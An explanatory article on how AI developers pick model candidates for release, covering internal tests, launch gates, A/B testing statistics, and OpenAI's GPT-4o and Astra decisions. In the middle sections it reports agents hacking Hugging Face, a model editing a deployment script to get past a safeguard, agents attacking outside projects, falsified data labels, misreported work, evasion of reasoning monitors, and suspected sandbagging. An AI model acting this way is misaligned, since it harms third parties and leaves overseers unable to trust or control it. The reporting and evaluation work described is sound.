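# How AI developers choose which model versions to release and which to retire

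## What is a candidate model, and how does one become the released version?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, replace them often, sometimes under a new name and sometimes under the old one with little announcement. Before each replacement, the developer usually has several versions to choose from, called *candidates* or *variants*. Developers choose among them using internal tests, trials on users and public rankings. Two candidates with nearly the same score in mathematics may differ a good deal in how they talk to people and how readily they agree with them, so the choice can matter to users even when the test results are close.

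### How one project yields many candidates

Developers train a model in two phases. In *pre-training*, the model learns from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The result is the *base model*, which can continue almost any text but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. All later training is called *post-training* and shapes how the model answers.

Commercial developers seldom publish how much computing each phase of training takes. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases its data, code and intermediate models, and its figures give a rough idea of the proportions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model took about 47 days to pre-train and about 9 to post-train, on a cluster of 1,024 specialised chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the whole run would cost $2.75 million. Pre-training takes more than four-fifths of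 the time, so a developer who has paid for one base model has good reason to try several ways of post-training it.

The institute made three kinds of model from its base: Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, for researchers who want to study one training method in isolation. These serve different purposes, so the choice is between versions of the same kind. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage of post-training several times, varying the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) and other settings. Each run produces a slightly different model, and someone has to choose among them.

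OpenAI trains ChatGPT following the same outline, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It takes a base model, trains it on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then applies reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, *reward signals* score them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Separate signals may track whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

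With several signals in play, the developer must decide how much each one counts. OpenAI published no formula, but the simplest arrangement is a weighted sum,

$$R(y) = \sum_i w_i \, r_i(y)$$

where $r_i(y)$ is the score that signal $i$ gives to response $y$, and $w_i$ is that signal's weight. Take some invented numbers. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval; a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy carries a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. With equal weights the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The order flips once the weight on accuracy drops below 0.625. Both answers and both signals stayed the same throughout, and yet training would now push the model the other way. A team that tries three sets of weights has three candidates, possibly with three different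 temperaments.

Candidate models can also differ in their training data. In an August 2024 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI described its continuing work on GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, as "adding good data, removing bad data" and trying out new research methods. In the same entry, it wrote that experiments showed users tended to prefer the new version, but that it could not say exactly how the answers differed because measuring and describing such changes was an open research problem.

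Some variants need no new training. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. In January 2026, OpenAI used one to make the default personality of its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational. That month it also shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning before it answers, after observing that users preferred faster replies. It shortened the longest setting by accident and restored it in February. The model a user talks to is therefore a combination of a base model, post-training, a system prompt and settings, and the developer can change any of them.

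### Choosing which adjustments to merge

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI published an account of how a candidate model becomes a released version. A week earlier, it had shipped a GPT-4o update that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. The process involves four choices: which adjustments to merge into a candidate, which candidates pass the internal tests, which one does best with users, and which released versions stay available.

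An update to ChatGPT usually starts as a collection of small changes to the training process, proposed by different people. OpenAI tests many of these changes separately before combining them into a single candidate model. The April 2025 candidate included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data.

A developer might test changes separately to avoid training a model for every combination. Ten possible adjustments, each either included or left out, give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible models, which is too many to train and test for a routine update. Testing each adjustment separately takes only ten trials, but those trials don't show how the changes interact. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial may together have made GPT-4o prone to flattery.

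The Allen Institute split the work similarly when it chose training data for the later part of building its base model. Ettinger and colleagues tested individual data sources in quick, separate trials, then ran "integration tests" on candidate mixtures, checking both the quality of the base model and how well it responded to post-training. They made early decisions on small models to save computing, and they describe a difficulty that any developer faces at this stage. Small models can do no better than random guessing on some tasks, and the differences between them can be hard to tell from noise. To compensate, the team pooled scores across related tasks, added test questions where results were noisy, and dropped some tasks. Developers may therefore accept or reject a change on rather thin evidence.

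### Passing the internal tests

Once the adjustments are in one model, that model is a full candidate, and OpenAI puts it through a review with several parts. The first part it lists is offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed prompts and tasks, without live users. They cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats the results as a proxy for how useful people will find the model.

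Experts at OpenAI also spend a good deal of time talking to each candidate, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". They know the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, and judge whether the candidate's manner fits it. OpenAI acknowledged that taste plays a part, but defended the practice as a way to catch problems that automated tests and user trials miss.

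Unlike the other two, safety evaluations were launch gates as of May 2025, meaning that a candidate had to pass them whatever its other scores. They dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. For the most capable models, it added tests for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and "red teaming", in which people inside and outside the company deliberately attack the model to find its weaknesses. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but it had used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. A candidate could do poorly on them and still be released. It could also be released despite expert testers' doubts, as the April update was.

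After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists an alignment evaluation (roughly, a test of whether the model stays within the limits people have set for it) that can block the model before the company's own staff use it. In the older process, the checks came only before public release.

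A developer can reject a candidate even when it is close to release. Most rejected candidates never get a public name, but one that did was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in late September 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the model fell short of what the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at reporting back to users on its work. Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

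### Winning with users

OpenAI's review ends with a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the company compares them with users on the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, and patterns of use. It then decides whether to launch.

The April 2025 update was chosen from many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Tests of intelligence and safety cut these versions to a handful, and OpenAI then compared several of them in A/B tests with users. The standout was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and came back more often from day to day. The vibe check on HH came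 after the A/B tests.

The two accounts may not conflict on the order of the checks. OpenAI's post lists the kinds of check, but the only order it specifies is that safety checks come before the user trial. The number of candidates matters more, because a trial of one version can only confirm or reject what the developer already favours, whereas a trial of five selects among them by users' clicks and return visits. Any trait that earns clicks and visits then has an advantage, whether or not the developer wanted it. The reporters' account is more specific, and OpenAI's post doesn't contradict it on the number of candidates, so it is probably the better guide to what happened that spring.

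OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o between its launch in May 2024 and the start of May 2025, all focused on personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's release notes list six dated updates in that period, including one that the company withdrew, which may explain the difference. Someone who used "GPT-4o" in September 2024 and again in April 2025 was using two different models under the same name.

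### Staying available

Selection continues after release, since a developer can still replace the new version with an earlier one, which is called a *rollback*. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to o4-mini, a small model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers.

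*Retirement*, the planned end of access, depends on different considerations from release. When OpenAI set dates in May 2026 for removing two older models from ChatGPT, it said that few people used them and that it wanted to serve newer models better. It has since described a more general plan. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes the company's intention to "generally continue to retire models that are two generations back", which frees computing capacity for newer ones. Under that plan GPT-5.6 leaves ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, a decision that drew loud complaints from people who preferred it. A developer can therefore retire a model that passed every test and remains popular with some users, because it wants the chips for something else. A model removed from one product may also remain available elsewhere. When OpenAI removed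 GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it made no change at that time for software developers who use its models through its programming interface.

### How outsiders know any of this

Most of what the public knows about how a candidate becomes the released version comes from the companies themselves, often after something has gone wrong. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows the title of OpenAI's own account, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared that account to a good post-mortem, the report engineers write after a system fails. The praise is fair, but the account leaves out the size of the A/B test, any evaluation scores, the weights of the reward signals and the number of candidates. Companies also write post-mortems only about failures that people noticed, so smooth launches and undetected poor choices leave no such document.

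Release notes cover ordinary launches, but they are closer to product copy. In its notes for 25 April 2025, OpenAI described GPT-4o as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes" but did not mention the new reward signal built from users' ratings. OpenAI later acknowledged that its notes had contained too little information.

*System cards*, the safety-testing reports that developers publish alongside models, are more substantial. In May 2025 OpenAI described them as reports for major new launches, but it has since widened their use. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026) covers an October update to models already in service, and includes sections on attempts to trick the models past their safety rules, answers about health, invented facts, and whether the models obey restrictions. In its shorter summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed that the model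 was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. But the summary compares Astra only with that predecessor, and doesn't describe the other candidates OpenAI rejected or how users responded to them in trials.

Interviews fill part of that gap. Without them, the name HH and the handful of finalists would be unknown outside the company. But readers cannot check what the interviewees said. Some spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs. Each group has its own reasons to remember events a certain way. The article also gives no test scores or trial sizes.

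The remaining source does not depend on companies' willingness to share information. Some developers test unreleased models under code names on public sites where visitors vote between answers, and researchers can collect the voting records. These records can reveal candidates that a company never announced, along with their ratings. They do not show the results of the company's private tests or its reasons for choosing the version it released.

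## Which internal tests can stop a candidate before users see it?

Most of the tests a developer runs on a candidate cannot stop its release. The candidate may do worse than its predecessor at answering health questions or admitting mistakes, and the developer may publish the result and release the model anyway. Outsiders often can't tell which tests can block a release and which scores the developer merely tracks, because developers report both side by side and seldom publish a pass mark.

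In May 2025, a poor result on OpenAI's deception tests did not normally block a launch. OpenAI later promised to block launches over model behaviour, and a group of its agents broke into another company's systems. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI had shelved a flagship model, partly because the model misreported its own work.

### Scores, gates and capability thresholds

Health results are a typical tracked score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra 64.7 points on HealthBench Professional, a test built around clinicians' use of chatbots, against 60.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Answers earn points from a checklist, so longer ones have more chances to score. To correct for this, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI presents these figures as comparisons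 with older models and sets no score that a candidate must reach. That is probably wise, because with a pass mark, an error in the scores could decide a launch. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after the launch, OpenAI revised Astra's health scores because it had set up the original run incorrectly.

A model can cross a capability threshold and still be released. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, classifies models by what they could do if misused. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and OpenAI released it. Crossing the threshold obliges the company to add safeguards, which at this level apply even to its own staff's use of the model. Gonzales (2026)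 reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the standard version refuses advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack, and that only a group of testers initially had access for advanced security work.

The threshold led OpenAI to pause some parts of Astra's development in August. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. OpenAI said at the time that it would eventually release Astra, but the conditions for release remained an open question.

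### Checks before employees use a model

Checking a candidate only before public release, as OpenAI did in 2025, makes sense for a chatbot, which can do little harm until people talk to it. It makes less sense for an agent, a model that can run commands, use software and act over many steps, because an agent can do damage during testing.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents working on a cybersecurity test hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Many of the publicly known incidents of this kind involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check just before public release would not have caught them.

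OpenAI's response included an alignment evaluation that could block Astra's internal use. Astra then went through a period of restricted use before wider access within the company. OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools, with alerts to people who can shut a task down, and paused any work that did not meet the new rules. In its account of internal deployment, OpenAI does not name the blocking tests or give the scores that would have failed the model.

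Two months later OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a more general scheme with three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments without live internet access. In the second stage its employees use the model for practical work, and in the third it goes to outside customers. A model needs a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI relies most on containment early on, when it has the least evidence about how the model behaves, and more on the model's own conduct as access widens.

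### How GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI justified Astra's release largely by comparing it with Sol, a model already in service. The system card reports these results, among others, from tests in which the right behaviour was to respect a limit:

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
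| Attacked a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with standing instructions on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The last two rows help estimate what customers would notice, because OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy that tells them when to stop and ask, for example before a purchase. With that policy, Sol's rate falls by more than half and the gap between the models shrinks from about 15 percentage points to 5. A few paragraphs of instructions could therefore give Sol a good part of Astra's advantage in the office tests.

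The planted target in the third row is a *honeypot*, bait that a well-behaved system should leave alone. OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face attack, in which difficult problems from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of hacking tasks, played a central part. In each task, the model must break into a specified system and retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves it got in. OpenAI chose the hardest problems and hid a second flag in nearby infrastructure outside the task. The second flag was easier to reach than the assigned one, but still difficult. Sol, at its maximum reasoning effort and without its usual safeguards, made a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time.

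A drop from 55.4% to zero could mean that OpenAI had trained the model on the test. The company denies building any honeypot training environments for this purpose, though its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If the denial is accurate, the effect of that training carried over to a new situation, which is what developers hope to see in an alignment test. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to the card that the test covers two planted services in unusually hard hacking problems, and that a zero there does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

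#### Replaying 54,218 coding tasks

The largest comparison used 54,218 past tasks that employees had given to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to the final turn and had each model generate that turn again. The models did not touch live systems. Another language model simulated the tools, sometimes running code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace to work out what a tool would have returned. An automated monitor then graded the new turn from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system.

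Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, about one task in 1,600, and Sol received 73, about one in 740. That is a reduction of 53%, but the counts are small. If the flags are treated as independent events, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between about 30% and 70%. Astra almost certainly did better on this measure, though it drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and then tried to use it.

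To measure how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Sol picked the simulated Astra transcript 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. The simulation was therefore imperfect but fairly convincing, although Sol may miss cues that Astra would notice.

A larger doubt is that the monitor judged misalignment by reading each model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works. Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so the monitor may have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour. This probably does not explain the whole difference in flags, because the most destructive actions tend to show in what a model does, whatever it writes. But it makes the 53% figure a weaker measure of conduct.

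OpenAI called the loss of monitorability substantial but deployed Astra anyway because it judged the model more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. The company evidently treated the readability of a model's reasoning as a tracked score that better results elsewhere could offset.

#### What outside testers found

OpenAI also gave outside testers access before release, and their results were more mixed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra sometimes attacked unrelated open-source software projects, writing malicious code and inventing identities to get it accepted. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It usually asked for permission to take certain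 steps, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

These exercises resemble OpenAI's honeypot test in that both give an agent a very hard hacking problem and a tempting way out of bounds. Astra never went out of bounds in OpenAI's test, but it did in about one in eight of the institute's runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. One possible explanation is that Astra often wrote that the institute's environment might be simulated, though the institute could not determine how much this affected Astra's actions.

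Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way. In OpenAI's coding simulation, the rate of evaluation awareness was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol after excluding every task where either model showed such awareness. When a model may recognise a test, passing it is evidence about ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both.

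### GPT-6.1 Astra fails to clear the bar

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. Users were to get the model in ChatGPT and Codex, according to Reuters in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

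The fullest account comes from the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. According to Mint's text of that report, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. But it was less honest about its work than its predecessor, and did not always tell users accurately what it had and had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorization, because it continued without asking permission and at times turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

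Jain described a trade-off behind the second fault. Developers want an agent to keep going when it meets an obstacle. OpenAI tracks the failure to do so as "model laziness", on which GPT-6.1 Astra had improved. But persistence also leads an agent to get past a refused login. Training that rewards finished tasks will tend to reward both kinds of persistence unless some other signal separates them. A candidate can therefore do better on most capability tests for the same reason that it does worse on scope, which is a good argument for judging scope separately (a later section compares gates with weighted scores).

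Some evidence suggests that a safety gate stopped the release, rather than a judgement call with other motives. The timing was bad for OpenAI. It shelved the model a day before its developer conference, an event it had used for launches in the past, and Anthropic released its Sonnet 5.5 model the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, also reports that Jain told reporters OpenAI holds models to a particularly high bar when it releases them to users.

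However, OpenAI also faced other pressure to withhold the model. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had joined calls for slower development earlier that month, and a Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week. OpenAI had also just paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round its internet restrictions, although the company said that GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case. Jain gave neither the model's scores nor the pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how far short it fell, or whether OpenAI would have made the same decision without these pressures.

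OpenAI's bar for release may have risen between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Astra. In the system card for GPT-5.6, released earlier in 2026, OpenAI disclosed that those models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. That sounds much like the scope problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, yet OpenAI still released GPT-5.6. The regression in GPT-6.1 Astra may have been larger. But the Hugging Face attack happened between the two decisions, and OpenAI says it strengthened its alignment requirements afterwards. A stricter bar could have kept back a model that behaved better than Sol, which customers were still using. Jain compared the candidate with its immediate predecessor, the previous Astra, which had improved greatly on Sol.

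Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI planned to keep the rejected candidate's underlying model and put it through further reinforcement learning for later versions. Since the base model takes most of the training time, rejecting a candidate wastes far less work than its capabilities might suggest. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists prices for a GPT-6.1 Sol, so a smaller 6.1 model did reach customers.

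### How GPT-6.2 Astra was judged

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, seven weeks after the shelving. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those for agents' work, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

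The omission of obstacles resembles the honesty problem that helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI evidently does not require a candidate to match its predecessor on every measure. The release appears to rest on an overall judgement that took in similar conduct on most tests, a few regressions that OpenAI considered tolerable, and extra safeguards. In one case, OpenAI fixed a fault before launch. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller version resisted jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its safety rules) less well than before, so it adjusted the point at which both refuse high-risk requests.

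Mowshowitz thinks parity is not good enough, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve and the work to become more demanding, so similar scores would mean lost ground. He also suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming, on tests of biological knowledge. OpenAI's tests showed little progress there, while a separate evaluation by Sequitur Research found large gains. The two evaluations could just as well have measured different things. But sandbagging would be especially serious for capability thresholds, because the model would seem to need fewer safeguards than it does.

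GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public at the "High" level for AI self-improvement, which roughly means that it can speed up AI research. As it had with Astra and cybersecurity, the company monitored the model more closely, contained it more tightly, and released it.

### Who decides, and under what written rules

According to OpenAI's account of 18 November, the company may review these decisions with its Safety Advisory Group, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording leaves open whether every launch reaches either body. OpenAI also now uses *safety cases*, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a given use, and wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

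Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels", in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reached one of the relevant levels needed a safety case before external launch, and a corporate governance body had to find that case adequate. As with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, how much the developer has to prove depends on what the model can do. Google DeepMind's framework mostly doesn't cover ordinary character flaws, such as flattery or overstating success.

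Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the versions in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether safeguards were sufficient, and the company had pledged to pause development if they were not. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, dropping that pledge and relying on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

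The case for the change is that if a careful company pauses, a less careful one may take the lead. But a developer can nearly always point to a competitor close behind, so the condition could excuse it from pausing just when the race is tightest. The rewrite also shows how easily a company can change release rules that it writes for itself. According to Asianet Newsable, Florida's attorney general has filed a motion to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification.

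## How does an A/B test choose between two versions of a chatbot?

An A/B test is meant to find out whether people dislike using a new version, which can happen even if it passed every internal test. The developer randomly assigns users to the new version or the current one, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. A before-and-after comparison doesn't ensure this, because people's use of a chatbot also changes with school holidays, news and rival launches.

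Internet companies ran A/B tests long before chatbots became popular. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Chatbot developers have adopted the method with few changes.

### Assigning users and choosing a metric

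*Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023), a standard overview, describes assigning users to versions at random and keeping each user on the same version at every visit. A chatbot test needs this consistency because one of its main measures is whether people come back. The developer starts with a small share of users to catch serious faults, then ideally moves to equal groups, which give the most precise comparison for a given number of users. The developer should also check that the group sizes match the plan. If two supposedly equal groups contain 160,000 and 157,000 people, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. More likely, a fault has dropped certain users from one group, making the comparison unfair.

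The developer also needs to agree in advance on a main metric for judging whether the new version has won. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend one that shows a change within about two weeks but still predicts long-term success, and they warn that obvious choices can fail. A worse search engine makes people search more, because they don't find the answer the first time. The number of messages people send to a chatbot can mislead in the same way.

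*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of Meta's chatbot tests. It covers 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each test typically gave 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the old one for a week. Meta used two main metrics. *Engagement breadth* is the share of periods in the week in which the average user was active. *Engagement depth* is the average amount of use among people who used the product.

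Depth can mislead, because the new version may change who counts as a user. Suppose 50 people send 20 messages each. With a better version, all 50 send just as many messages, and ten newcomers send two each. The average falls from 20 messages per user to 17, although nobody uses the product less. Reporting breadth alongside depth, as Meta does, helps reveal this.

Each signal that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT has a weakness. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come only from people who press a button. Side-by-side choices are cleaner, but they capture a first impression of one answer. Patterns of use cover everyone in the test, but their meaning is often unclear. In a trial of coding agents, *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) found that people sent 32% fewer messages when the agent ran on GPT-5 than when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Fewer messages could mean either that the work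 was finished sooner or that people gave up earlier. The paper concluded that they gave up earlier, because they were also less satisfied with GPT-5 and saved 16% fewer code changes to their shared projects.

### Guardrails and the decision rule

Alongside the main metric, developers track *guardrail metrics*, which the new version must not worsen. For a chatbot, these might include response time, errors and the rate of harmful answers. Kohavi and Longbotham describe a test at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where longer advertisements with extra links raised revenue but slowed pages down and worsened measures of user engagement. To make room for the longer advertisements, the team showed fewer of them per search. The new design still earned tens of millions of dollars more a year, and users were no worse off.

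*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends launching the new version if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail metric is significantly *non-inferior*, meaning that the data rule out a decline larger than a margin set beforehand. This rule is much stricter than launching when no guardrail metric is significantly worse. A tiny test will almost never find a significant decline, so a developer could pass the looser rule by testing too few people, but such a test would fail the non-inferiority rule.

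The stricter rule can also block good versions. If a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it passes all ten only 11% of the time. The paper therefore works out corrections that keep the overall error rates within chosen limits. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 launch describes a decision made by judgement rather than a fixed rule, with positive signals from users outweighing the doubts of expert testers.

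### How many users a test needs

A small difference between two groups can easily be luck, so the size of the test determines which differences a developer can detect. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, explain a widely used rule of thumb. For a yes-or-no metric, such as whether a user returned, the number of users needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

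where $p$ is the current rate and $\Delta$ is the smallest change that the developer wants to detect. The rule assumes the usual standards of 5% significance (if the versions are really equal, the test finds a difference only 5% of the time) and 80% power (if the change is real, the test finds it 80% of the time).

The 16 comes from those two standards. The *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference, is $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. The measured difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For it to exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in total. Setting $\Delta$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives $15.7\,p(1-p)/\Delta^2$. Kohavi and colleagues round the 15.7 up to 16.

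Because $\Delta$ is squared, halving the change that a developer wants to detect means testing four times as many people:

| Change to detect | Users needed per group |
|---|---|
| Return rate rises from 50% to 51% | 40,000 |
| Return rate rises from 50% to 50.5% | 160,000 |
| A harm affecting 0.15% of users rises by 20% | about 270,000 |
| A harm affecting 0.07% of users rises by 20% | about 570,000 |
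| A harm affecting 0.07% of users rises by 10% | about 2.3 million |

A gain of half a percentage point matters because large products grow by adding up such gains. In October 2025, OpenAI aimed to raise ChatGPT's daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises a New York Times article by Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

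#### Detecting a rare harm

The harm rates in the table come from OpenAI's published estimates. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder calculated in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that the first figure amounts to about 560,000 people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. These estimates count people who showed signs, whatever the cause, so they don't measure how many ChatGPT made worse. OpenAI warned that its figures may change significantly as its methods improve.

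If a new version raised the 0.07% rate by a fifth, about 112,000 more people would show such signs each week. ChatGPT has enough users to detect this increase, since a test group of one user in a thousand would include 800,000 people. But a large test helps only if the developer measures the harm. OpenAI acknowledged that its A/B tests in April 2025 lacked the right signals to show how flattering the new GPT-4o was.

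Affected users are hard to detect. OpenAI's detection system flags some people who are well, because a stricter one would miss too many who are not. Suppose it flagged one healthy user for every affected one, and flagged healthy users at the same rate in both groups. The measured rate would double to 0.14% while the increase to detect stayed the same, so the test would need about 1.1 million users per group instead of 570,000. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in difficult conversations agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so some of the uncertainty is about what counts as a bad answer.

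OpenAI therefore also relies on offline tests made up of hard cases. On more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations, an updated GPT-5 gave answers that met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time, against 27% for the previous version. A thousand conversations are enough to show a gap that wide, but the same comparison among ordinary users would need hundreds of thousands of people. Because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty, the scores can't predict how many users a candidate would harm. For rare harms, requiring a candidate to pass offline tests before launch is probably still the better first defence, with the A/B test as a check on those results.

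### How often a winning version is really better

Significance at the 5% level does not mean that a winner has a 95% chance of being better. That chance also depends on how often new ideas work. If $\pi$ is the share of tested ideas that have no real effect, then the share of winners that are false is

$$\frac{0.025\,\pi}{0.025\,\pi + 0.8\,(1-\pi)}$$

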